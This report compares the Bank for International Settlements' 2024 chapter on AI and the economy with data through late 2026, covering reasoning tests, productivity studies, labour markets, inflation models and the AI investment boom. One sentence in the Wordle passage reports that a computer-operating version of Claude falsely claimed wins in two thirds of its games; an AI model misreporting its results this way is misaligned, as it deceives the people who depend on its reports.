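# The BIS's 2024 chapter on artificial intelligence and the economy, and how its expectations compare with later data

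## What the BIS published in June 2024 and which of its statements can be tested

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank for central banks. It was founded in 1930, and the central banks of 63 jurisdictions own it. It provides banking services, brings central bankers and financial regulators together, and publishes research for policymakers, but it does not set any country's interest rates. Its Annual Economic Report reviews the past year in the world economy and advises governments and central banks on what to do next. In the latest, *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the BIS credited investment in artificial intelligence (AI) with helping global growth withstand higher tariffs, and called for sustainable public finances.

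The BIS devoted a chapter of its 2024 annual report to AI. It published the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), on 25 June, five days before the rest of the report. In a press release the same day, *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), the bank urged policymakers to anticipate AI's effects on the economy and to use AI in their own work. On 30 June, Hyun Song Shin, then the BIS's head of research and now governor of the Bank of Korea, presented the chapter to the bank's annual general meeting in *Artificial Intelligence and the economy* (Shin, 2024).

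### The economic terms

The BIS argument depends on how AI affects aggregate supply, which is what the whole economy can produce, and aggregate demand, which is what households, firms and governments want to buy. AI affects supply through labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked (the BIS used output per employee). A firm can raise labour productivity by buying more machines, so economists also use a narrower measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If AI lets the same staff produce more with the same equipment, TFP rises and supply grows. Demand may also grow, because firms spend on data centres and households that feel richer buy more.

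AI's effect on inflation depends on whether supply or demand rises first. If supply rises first, the effect is disinflationary, meaning that inflation falls, though prices may still rise more slowly. This is why the BIS emphasized anticipation, or whether households and firms foresee the future productivity gains from AI and act on them now. A family that buys a car today because it expects AI to raise its income in five years adds to demand before the extra supply exists.

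AI exposure and displacement are easy to confuse. Exposure is how far the abilities used in a job or industry overlap with what AI can do, whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Displacement is the loss of work because AI takes over tasks that people did. Exposure is also measured in different ways. The notes to the 2024 chapter refer to an index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS staff bulletin from July 2026 (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), measures a US sector's exposure by the share of data scientists among its employees. An office of claims processors could score high on an index of abilities and close to zero on the share of data scientists.

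### What the BIS thought AI was, and how fast it was spreading

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content from an instruction in ordinary language. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The BIS saw the novelty in the ability to impose mathematical structure on unstructured data, such as text, pictures and sound. The model turns each word into an array of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. Arithmetic on these points recovers relations between meanings. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". Newer models also take in the surrounding text, so "bond" has a different position in a passage about treasuries than in one about spies.

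LLMs matter economically because one model can do many different jobs on request, such as sorting images and translating documents. Before LLMs, a company needed training data, programmers and a separate model for each job.

The BIS cited "some commentators" for the idea that AI might be a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads through most industries and makes other inventions possible, but in much of its later reasoning the BIS treated the idea as probable. Adoption of such technologies typically follows a J-curve, slow at first and then faster. The BIS expected a steeper J-curve for AI because the tools were easy to use and cost users almost nothing, and because households and firms in every industry had adopted them early.

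A country could adopt AI quickly and widely before its productivity rises much. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a separate "productivity J-curve", in which gains inside individual firms add up to national gains only gradually.

The BIS reported that nearly half of US households had used generative AI tools in the past 12 months, a measure that counts a single try the same as daily use. For firms, it relied on an April 2023 McKinsey survey of 1,684 participants worldwide, which sorted respondents in each industry into regular users, occasional users and people with no exposure. Because the survey measured people's contact with the tools, it supports the claim that every industry had users, but it is much weaker evidence that firms were "already integrating AI in their daily operations".

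The graph that compares ChatGPT with earlier technologies has a worse problem. Its vertical axis gives the percentage of US households, which may be a fair description for computers or electric power. But according to the BIS notes, the ChatGPT line is a proxy, calculated by dividing the peak number of website visits worldwide between November 2022 and April 2023 by the number of people in the world with an internet connection. One person can make many visits, and the data aren't limited to the United States. AI probably did spread faster than electricity, but readers can't tell from this graph how much faster.

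Later evidence on firms' use of AI is mixed. In July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues described many firms as still in a "wait-and-see" phase, trying the technology out while unsure about regulation, costs and reliability. They also reported that nearly 80% of firms in recent earnings calls, where companies explain their results to investors, had indicated plans to automate a growing share of production. This figure is not comparable with the 2023 survey because it measures plans rather than daily use and leaves out small private firms, which hold no such calls. AI firms' revenues are another sign of use, and by September BIS (2026) judged them, along with the firms' investment and market value, large enough to matter for many economies.

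None of these figures measures household use. The July bulletin covers households mainly through the wealth effects of rising share prices. Properly updating the "nearly half" figure would require asking a comparable sample of US households the same question, with the same 12-month window.

### The birthday puzzle and the limits of reasoning

The BIS concluded that AI might manage tasks that require moderate cognitive abilities but was "not yet able to perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment". Its main evidence was a small experiment in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2024), published that January.

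They used a logic puzzle that went viral in 2015. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday: 15, 16 or 19 May; 17 or 18 June; 14 or 16 July; 14, 15 or 17 August. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert then says he does not know the birthday and is sure Bernard does not know it either. Bernard replies that he now knows it, and Albert replies that he now knows it too.

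The solution takes three steps:

1. The days 18 and 19 each appear once in the list, so Bernard would have known the answer at once had he heard either. Albert can rule this out only if his month is neither May (which contains the 19th) nor June (which contains the 18th). That leaves July and August.
2. Bernard can now name the date. He could not do so if his day were 14, which appears in both remaining months. That leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August.
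3. Albert can now name it as well. With August he would still face two dates, so the answer is 16 July.

Perez-Cruz and Shin gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the puzzle three times in its original wording, clearing its memory after each run. It made no mistakes. Then they changed the names and replaced the months with October, January, April and December. The days and the logic stayed the same, so the answer became 16 April. GPT-4 got two of the three runs wrong. In the first, it mentioned May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle, and confidently answered 17 December. In the third, it reached 16 April, but without valid reasoning.

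The stray "May" and "June" are revealing because they can only have come from text the model had met in training. Still, the experiment consisted of six runs of one model on one puzzle. *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"* explains that Perez-Cruz and Shin did not try prompts that ask the model to work step by step, because they considered such prompting beside the point. The annex also gives the new names, Jonnie, John and Jon, which are much easier to mix up than Cheryl, Albert and Bernard, so the change was not quite as incidental as Perez-Cruz and Shin supposed. They expected the flaw to vanish soon, once their own published solution had entered the training text of later models. The BIS chapter generalised from a failure on one altered puzzle to a whole class of tasks, which was more than the experiment could support, though it added "at least in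 the near term".

A year later, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, had models play Wordle, a game in which the player has six tries to find a five-letter word. OpenAI's o1, a newer model, won 50 of 63 games from screenshots of the board. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* describes o1 as breaking a hard problem into smaller ones and solving them in turn. In one game, o1 deliberately sacrificed a guess to gather information, a kind of planning that human players take time to learn. Most of its losses began when it misread a tile's colour. A version of Anthropic's Claude that operated the computer by itself won 17 of the 63 and falsely claimed to have won in two thirds of all games. By then, Perez-Cruz and Shin's concern had shifted from whether models can reason to whether they notice their own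 mistakes.

The 2024 finding partly held for the next generation of models. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers edited well-known puzzles until they became trivial, and models including o1 and its successor o3 often repeated steps from the hard original. But every model did better when the same trivial problem was presented in a different setting, which is evidence that the errors came more from memory of the famous puzzle than from an inability to solve the easy one.

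By 2026 the judgement no longer fitted, as three publications of that year help to show:

- In March, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor of capability across ten benchmarks in an analysis of 156 models, meaning that a model strong on one test tends to be strong on the others. They also reported that models still stumble on some tasks that people find trivial.
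- In June, in BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the bank wrote that AI "competes directly with human cognitive abilities", and it modelled a future in which AI systems generate new ideas themselves, a scenario that it called a possibility and not yet a reality.
- In July, Aldasoro and colleagues attributed sizeable productivity gains to the automation of parts of non-routine cognitive tasks.

The weaknesses reported in the March paper are real, but models are weak at some tasks and strong at others. The strongest models of late 2026 sustain long chains of logical reasoning in mathematics and programming, which the BIS described in 2024 as out of reach.

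In 2024 the BIS suggested that AI might benefit workers whose tasks require logical reasoning, such as nurses who interpret x-rays with its help, and might make other tasks obsolete, such as summarising documents, processing claims or answering standard emails. The bank separated the two groups roughly where it thought AI's ability to reason ended. If AI can reason beyond that limit, many analysts, programmers and lawyers become more exposed than they were. Only data on pay and employment can show whether they gain or lose from it.

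### From prose to testable statements

The chapter mixes four sorts of statement, and they need different treatment.

The BIS put a number on only one forecast for the whole economy. In a footnote, it wrote that AI would add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. It took this range from other people's estimates and noted a lower one alongside it. December 2026 is about a quarter of the way through that decade.

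Forecasts that give only a direction are more common, such as the forecast that AI will raise aggregate supply. Any change in the predicted direction would confirm these forecasts, and because they have no dates, a disappointing year would not fully refute them.

Conditional statements are the easiest to misreport. The BIS wrote that inflation would eventually rise if the effects on demand came to outweigh the early gain in supply. The trade publication Central Banking left out this condition in its headline, *BIS predicts AI will be inflationary in long term*. Testing a conditional statement requires measuring the condition as well as the outcome. For example, if households anticipate gains from AI, inflation data cannot test a prediction about what happens when households do not anticipate them.

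One can check whether central banks followed the BIS's recommendations, such as pooling data and tools, and whether the reasons behind them held up, but the recommendations themselves are neither true nor false. Warnings that something "could" happen are nearly as hard to test, since a risk may have been real even if the event did not happen within two years.

| Statement from 2024 | Condition | Horizon | Measure that would test it |
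|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds 0.5–1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth | None | Next decade | Growth of output per employee, against an estimate of growth without AI |
| Adoption follows a steeper J-curve than for earlier technologies | None | Undated | Repeated surveys of households and firms with unchanged questions |
| AI cannot do tasks that need logical reasoning and judgement | None | "Near term" | Results on new or altered problems, and on complete work tasks |
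| Demand for labour rises across the board | AI raises TFP to a similar extent in all industries | Undated | Employment and wages by industry, with TFP by industry |
| AI lowers inflation at first | Households do not fully anticipate the gains | Short run | Inflation, with household expectations and spending |
| AI raises inflation at first | Households anticipate the gains | Short run | The same |
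| Inflation rises later | Demand effects outweigh the initial gain in supply | "Over time" | Inflation, with estimates of spare capacity |
| Shocks pass into prices faster | Pricing by algorithm spreads to more firms | Undated | Frequency of price changes and speed of pass-through |
| Market swings grow larger | Financial firms rely on the same few algorithms | Undated | Trading behaviour in periods of stress |

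Most of these measures also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The BIS review of the year to mid-2026 includes steep US tariff increases and a conflict in the Middle East that closed the Strait of Hormuz and drove up energy prices. A higher inflation rate in 2026 therefore counts against the disinflationary path only if it remains after adjusting for oil prices.

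## Productivity and jobs: the 2024 expectations against the data

The BIS took its range of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year from two 2023 publications, one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek for the Brookings Institution and one by Goldman Sachs. The lower estimate in the same endnote came from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who put the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

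Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and the BIS range is for labour productivity, although Leonardo Gambacorta of the BIS listed Acemoglu's figure as labour productivity in an April 2025 presentation. If firms add equipment in step with output, labour productivity eventually grows at roughly the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, Acemoglu's 0.066 points become 0.11, still far below the 0.5 at the bottom of the BIS range. The conversion matters more for the newer estimates that Aldasoro and colleagues collected in their July 2026 bulletin. Their median TFP gain of about 0.5 points a year is equivalent to roughly 0.8 points of labour productivity, which is well inside the BIS range.

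Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would profitably take over within ten years (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on that work (about 14.4%). The savings estimate came from some of the same worker studies that the BIS cites, so the disagreement is mostly about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu counted about 20% of work as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate less than a quarter of that. If firms automated all the exposed work at the same saving, TFP would rise by 2.9% over the decade, equivalent to labour productivity growing just under 0.5 percentage points a year faster. Given what AI can do in late 2026, the 4.6% looks too low. The calculation also leaves out faster innovation, which the BIS expected to add to productivity later.

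The optimistic estimates are no more certain. Gambacorta's BIS slides list an estimate of about 2.5% a year for Baily and colleagues, but the BIS had previously cited their paper for a range with a maximum of 1.5%.

Compounded over ten years, the BIS range would leave output per worker about 5% to 16% higher than it would have been without AI. After two and a half years, roughly the time since June 2024, the difference would be 1.3% to 3.8% if the gains arrived evenly. It would be smaller if productivity followed a J-curve, with most of the gains coming late in the decade.

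### The experiments on workers

The BIS relied heavily on studies of people doing one kind of task. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised productivity by 14%. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT needed 40% less time, and the quality of their texts was 18% higher.

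The BIS also reported that developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, "could code more than twice as many projects per week". The Copilot trial timed programmers on one task, writing a small web server, and did not measure their weekly output. Those with the assistant finished about 56% sooner. Someone who needs 44% of the time could in principle do 2.3 times as many such tasks in a week, but only if they did no other work.

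The bank's own evidence came from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that gave some of its programmers an LLM named CodeFuse in September 2023. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) matched 335 programmers who used it with non-users of similar experience and past output, drawn from a pool of 884, and compared how much each group's output changed. Users produced 55% more lines of code, but only programmers with up to one year of experience gained. CodeFuse wrote about a third of the extra code, and the rest probably came from the time it freed for other coding.

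Matching is weaker than random assignment, because programmers who took up the tool may have had more code to write in those weeks anyway. According to *Generative AI and labour productivity*, seniors gained less because they used the tool less, not because it was less useful to them, since they accepted the same share of its suggestions as juniors did. But seniors chose when to use CodeFuse, so an equal acceptance rate can't show that it would have helped with the work they did without it.

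Lines of code are a poor measure of output, because a programmer who replaces 300 clumsy lines with 40 good ones has done useful work but scores badly. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* uses a better measure, completed tasks. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a coding assistant to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, those using the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers again gained more.

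At least one trial found that AI slowed people down. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported that the developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own gains.

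Evidence on who benefits also conflicts. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, studied the spread of AI-written code among programmers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that all of the gain went to experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code (37% against 27%) but hardly benefited. At Ant Group the pattern was the reverse. The settings differ, and "experienced" at Ant Group meant anyone with more than a year on the job, but it is now less certain than it seemed in 2024 that AI mainly helps beginners.

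### Why large gains shrink on the way to the national accounts

Before software reaches users, people must decide what to build, then review, test and release the code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in writing code led to much smaller gains in releases. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

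They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another: at zero, output depends entirely on the scarcer input, and high values mean that either will do. A standard production function shows what 0.25 implies. With AI effort *A*, human effort *H* and, for illustration, equal weights on the two, output is

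*Y* = (0.5 *A*⁻³ + 0.5 *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited *A* raises it by no more than 26%, because human effort then limits output. This estimate reflects how firms worked with the tools of the period, and the limit would rise if AI also took over reviewing and testing, as it increasingly can.

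Studies of whole firms capture some of these bottlenecks. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. Productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so comparing adopters with other firms would mislead. The researchers instead used the adoption rate of similar American firms as a proxy for each European firm's exposure to AI. They estimated that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4%. The method fails if something else raised productivity at the same kinds of firm on both continents, such as a boom in demand for their products.

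The 4% is a one-time rise in a firm's level of productivity, whereas the BIS range is an addition to annual growth. If firms producing half of Europe's output adopted AI over five years and each gained 4%, the economy would gain 2% in total, or about 0.4 points a year. That is slightly below the BIS range, and it would continue after the five years only if adoption kept spreading or the tools kept improving. The benefits were concentrated in medium and large firms and depended on spending on software, data and training.

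Aldasoro and colleagues reported in the July bulletin that labour productivity grew faster over two years in economies that had scored higher on an index of AI preparedness in 2023. The index measures conditions that favour the use of AI, not use itself. Good digital infrastructure and skilled workers can also raise productivity growth without AI, so this correlation is weak evidence of an AI effect.

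### The official productivity figures

US productivity growth has been strong. Productivity at businesses outside farming rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The higher figure in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) is the same agency's annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity rose by about 0.9% in the quarter itself. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

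It is tempting to take the older average as the trend without AI and credit AI with the difference. The answer then depends almost entirely on the trend one picks:

| Assumed growth without AI | Left over from the latest 2.1% | Comparison with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (average for 2007–19) | 0.6 points | Inside the BIS range |
| 2.0% | 0.1 points | Close to Acemoglu's estimate after conversion |
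| 2.2% (average since late 2019) | −0.1 points | No visible gain |

A half-point change in the assumed trend would cancel out the low end of the BIS range, and nobody knows the trend that precisely. Three of the nearly seven years since late 2019 came before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the whole improvement. Productivity also grew no faster in the latest year than its average since 2019, though one might expect faster growth if AI had recently begun to add a lot.

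Revisions are also large. According to the Times of Oman report, the statisticians raised annualised growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a correction of more than 0.5 points.

Other causes could explain the same productivity figures. Output rose at an annualised 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked rose by 0.1%, and firms that are reluctant to hire can temporarily get more output from their existing staff, with or without AI. New data centres raise capital per worker, which lifts labour productivity even if TFP doesn't change. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that a lack of hiring is keeping productivity down.

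Productivity growth looks weaker in the euro area. In the year to the third quarter, output grew by 1.3%, employment by 0.4% and hours worked by 0.5%, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). Output per worker therefore rose by about 0.9%, and output per hour by about 0.8%.

Ireland, where multinational companies book large and irregular profits, distorts even these modest figures. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026), the earlier estimate, shows Irish output falling by 7.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and rising by 10.2% in the second. In the first quarter it was 13.4% lower than a year before. Ireland accounts for roughly 4% of the euro area economy, so this decline took about half a percentage point off the area's annual growth, as much as AI would add under the BIS's low estimate. The gap with the United States is also weak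 evidence of AI's effect, since US productivity was growing faster long before generative AI.

All these figures are compatible with both the BIS range and Acemoglu's estimate. An AI contribution of 1.5 percentage points a year since mid-2024 is harder to reconcile with them, because US productivity would then have grown only about 0.6% a year without AI.

### Why the BIS did not forecast employment

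The BIS described three ways AI can affect demand for labour. Higher productivity makes each worker more valuable to employers, new tasks create jobs, and displacement removes existing ones. A hospital that uses AI to read scans faster may take more patients and hire more nurses. It may also need people to check the AI's readings, while its typists lose their jobs. The overall effect can be positive or negative, and the BIS's diagram marks it with a question mark.

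The BIS could have guessed at the sizes of these effects, but a companion policy brief by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues explained why they are hard to estimate. Economists can use their judgement to sort occupations into those that AI will help and those it will replace, but then they risk assuming the answer. Alternatively, they can start with an exposure measure that doesn't distinguish between the two and use a model to calculate where labour moves. Neither method shows how many new tasks will appear.

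The chapter made one conditional forecast, that demand for labour would rise "across the board" if AI raised TFP to a similar extent in all industries. The condition has not held so far. In July 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues described the productivity gains as uneven across sectors and countries, so weak hiring in some industries doesn't refute the forecast.

### Early signs in the labour market

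There is no sign yet of mass displacement. Euro area employment was stable in the third quarter of 2026 and slightly higher than a year earlier, according to Eurostat, and Times of Oman cites US figures for September 2026 of 5.4 million hires and 1.6 million layoffs, both roughly stable. Aldasoro and colleagues also judged displacement limited, but found some softening:

- Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in sectors with high AI exposure than in sectors with low exposure.
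- Unemployment rose by 0.75 points between 2023 and 2025 in countries with high AI preparedness, and was flat in the others.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. The sectors with the most data scientists include technology and finance, where many firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The countries with high preparedness are mostly rich, and rich countries share other economic conditions. Still, both results point towards displacement and would be unexpected if AI only helped workers.

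The best-known evidence on young workers comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work rather than assist people.

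Critics reply that late 2022 was also when technology companies ended their hiring boom and higher interest rates began to have an effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, which answers part of this objection, but not the possibility that firms stop recruiting graduates first whenever they need to save money. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no discernible disruption in the wider labour market, and noted that shifts in the mix of occupations had begun before ChatGPT. The two findings can both be true, because a decline among a group as small as 23-year-old programmers could easily fail to show up in data on the whole workforce.

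Call centres are a more direct test because the 14% gain was also measured in customer support. In July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues saw early signs of displacement there but gave no figure for the jobs lost.

### If juniors gain most, why hire fewer of them?

The worker studies seem to imply that young staff should be in demand. If CodeFuse makes a beginner 55% more productive, hiring one should be better value than before.

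Whether firms hire more beginners depends on how much extra work they want done. If a company's ten junior programmers each become 55% more productive, six or seven of them can do what ten did. The company needs more than ten only if it wants over 55% more code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives a reason to doubt that it does, because the senior staff who review and release the code become the bottleneck. A senior programmer can also give the AI small jobs that used to go to a trainee.

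The experiments also measured people who already had jobs, comparing juniors who used AI with juniors who didn't. An employer deciding whether to recruit instead compares having a junior who uses AI with having no junior. An AI tool can make juniors more productive and still reduce what an employer gains by hiring one.

Weak hiring hurts the young even when AI plays no part, because graduates need to be hired, while experienced workers can stay in the jobs they have. Aldasoro and colleagues describe several countries as having "low hiring, low firing" labour markets. In *Old workers, young machines*, Rees (2026) found that AI and robots most readily replace jobs in industries with younger workforces, such as finance, and have less scope in agriculture and health, where workers are older. This finding makes displacement of the young more plausible, but it concerns what firms could automate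 and doesn't count jobs already lost.

### Inequality

The BIS thought AI could widen inequality if it destroyed jobs faster than the economy created them, or if its benefits went mainly to some occupations. It also warned that elderly people and others with few digital skills could fall further behind. Part of its evidence was a survey of 893 Americans, in which men and people with higher incomes or more education expected to benefit more from generative AI. Because the survey measured expectations in 2024, it is little evidence of who has gained since.

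Later evidence on AI and inequality is mixed. Several of the worker studies found that AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers in the same job. But the European study by Aldasoro and colleagues found that gains went mainly to medium and large firms and that wages were higher at firms that adopted AI, which could widen pay gaps between people working for different employers. In the United States, labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Times of Oman. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, while productivity rose by 2.1%. A falling labour share fits the BIS's concern, but it doesn't measure how pay is divided among workers, and none of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

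## Output and inflation: the BIS model against the investment boom

In the BIS's view, AI's effect on inflation depends on whether supply or demand rises first. This view comes from a model that four of its economists published in April 2024 as *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) described the model's parts in slides for a conference at the Bank of Spain that October.

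### How the model works

The model needs to know which industries AI affects most. For this the economists used the 2021 exposure index, which has four steps:

1. Survey respondents say whether each of 10 AI applications could help with each of 52 workplace abilities. Their answers give every pair a score from 0 to 1.
2. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure, from 0 to 10.
3. An occupation's exposure is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much the job uses each. If a job relied 75% on an ability with a score of 8 and 25% on one with a score of 3, it would score 6.75.
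4. An industry's exposure is the average over its occupations, weighted by employment.

Finance and insurance come out near the top, and agriculture near the bottom. The scores record the respondents' opinions, not actual use of AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues then assumed that AI raises TFP growth for ten years, and used the index to divide the gain among industries. In their model, each industry buys inputs from the others in the proportions given by US input-output tables, so cheaper legal work, for example, lowers costs for the builders who pay for it. Households work, spend and save. The central bank follows a Taylor-type rule, raising the interest rate when inflation or output is too high and lowering it when they are too low.

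The economists assumed the productivity gain, so their finding that AI raises output is not evidence that it will. The model is more informative about where and when the effects appear. An industry's exposure to AI had little to do with its long-run output growth, and what it produces mattered more. For the same rise in aggregate productivity, output grew twice as much when AI affected industries that make consumption goods as when it affected those that make investment goods, because of the links between industries. The exposure index varies little between industries, so the main results are close to what an equal productivity gain in every industry would give.

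### Two paths for inflation

In one version of the model, nobody foresees the gains. Firms can produce more at lower cost, but households spend only a little more because they don't yet know they will be richer. Inflation falls and the central bank cuts its interest rate. Later, as incomes grow, spending catches up, inflation climbs above its starting point, and the central bank raises the rate above its original level. In the other version, households and firms foresee all ten years of gains. Households spend some of their future income straight away, and inflation rises at once.

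Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose AI raises what the economy can supply by 1%, and every 1% of excess demand adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation. If demand rises by 0.4%, it falls short of supply by 0.6%, and inflation falls by 0.12 points. If demand rises by 1.5%, it exceeds supply by 0.5%, and inflation rises by 0.1 points. In the first case, inflation rises above its starting point only if demand later exceeds supply, which would not happen if demand stopped at 0.9%.

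The chapter kept that "if". Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, suggested that demand might stay weak because displaced workers who lack the skills that new jobs require stay unemployed for longer and spend less. The Central Banking headline about long-term inflation left out the "if", but it is closer to the model than to the chapter, because moderate inflation does eventually follow in the working paper. The slides summarise expectations as mattering "for path, not for destination".

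That destination also depends on the central bank. Take a textbook rule, leaving out its response to output:

*i* = *r* + *π* + 0.5(*π* − 2)

Here *i* is the policy rate, *π* is inflation, 2 is the inflation target, and *r* is the central bank's estimate of the natural rate of interest. The natural rate is the rate after inflation that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Suppose the estimate is 1%, but AI has raised the true natural rate to 1.5%. Inflation then settles at 3%, where *i* − *π* equals 1.5. If the central bank raised its estimate to 1.5%, inflation would settle at 2%. A forecast of permanently higher inflation therefore depends partly on how well the forecaster expects central banks to respond.

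The BIS considered the disinflationary start "more likely" because earlier general-purpose technologies had lowered inflation at first, but it named no episodes and gave no figures. An important difference now is that a household can spend more because AI has raised the value of its shares, even if it has no view about AI. In the July 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues included this wealth effect and described the opposite sequence, with upward pressure on inflation first and disinflation later, as productivity gains spread. Two of the bulletin's four authors had also built the 2024 model.

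### A boom led by investment

Spending on AI came well before any clear rise in national productivity. The BIS's 2026 annual report cites some estimates that AI-related investment contributed roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025. Bank of Italy governor Fabio Panetta (2026), in *Trade and finance in a fragmented world*, put world growth in 2025 at 3.3%, half a point above the forecast, and gave the AI boom as the main reason.

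According to the July bulletin, US spending on data centres and on factories for IT equipment had risen steeply to 0.8% of GDP. A category that small can't by itself add a full point to growth in a year, so the one-point estimate must also count software and other equipment, or knock-on effects. Much of the equipment was also imported, and GDP excludes imports. Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing, so if this spending stayed at 0.8% of GDP, its contribution would be close to zero.

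Higher share prices also added to demand. AI firms made up 24% of the value of the US stock market in 2022 and 40% in 2025, and Aldasoro and colleagues found that the higher valuations supported consumption, notably in the United States.

In the model's anticipated case, consumption rises at the expense of investment, and output growth slows. Nearly the opposite happened. Business investment grew faster in the countries best prepared for AI, and their total investment was higher too, so the boom doesn't seem to have displaced housing or public works. In Europe, investment made up for weak consumption. The model differs from events because it assumes productivity can rise without anyone building data centres first.

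Whether the extra spending goes on cars or on servers hardly matters for the direction of inflation, since demand exceeds supply by 0.5% either way in the invented example. It matters a great deal for output, because the model has growth slowing in a period when AI investment sped it up. It also changes what may happen next. Servers, unlike cars, add to what the economy can produce later, but firms can cancel investment far more abruptly than households cut everyday spending. The BIS compared the boom with the canal and railway manias and the dotcom years, all of which ended in a reversal of investment.

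The chapter made the path of inflation depend on whether "households and businesses" foresee the gains from AI, as if they would do so together. In 2025, mainly firms and investors acted on expectations. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist whom Ferrero quotes in slides on AI and monetary policy, said in February 2026 that these expectations were "boosting demand well ahead of any realized supply gains". A test of the chapter that used only household surveys would therefore have missed most of this effect.

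The pressure is visible in export prices for US goods with high AI content, which climbed markedly over two years while those of other goods fell or barely moved. Semiconductor producers in Korea, Malaysia and elsewhere gained from the higher prices, and countries that import chips paid more. The BIS also reported bottlenecks in advanced chips, electricity and grid equipment, and said demand for computing power was already putting pressure on electricity prices.

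But higher chip prices alone do not amount to inflation. If an item makes up 2% of household spending and its price rises by 10%, the direct effect is a one-time 0.2% rise in consumer prices. The effect is larger or lasts longer only if the increase spreads to other prices and wages, or if demand exceeds supply across the economy.

### Tariffs and oil in the same figures

US inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target in 2026. In July, Axios (2026) reported that economists expected the Fed's preferred measure to show annual inflation of 3.7% for June, or 3.3% excluding food and energy. Inflation then accelerated in October, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

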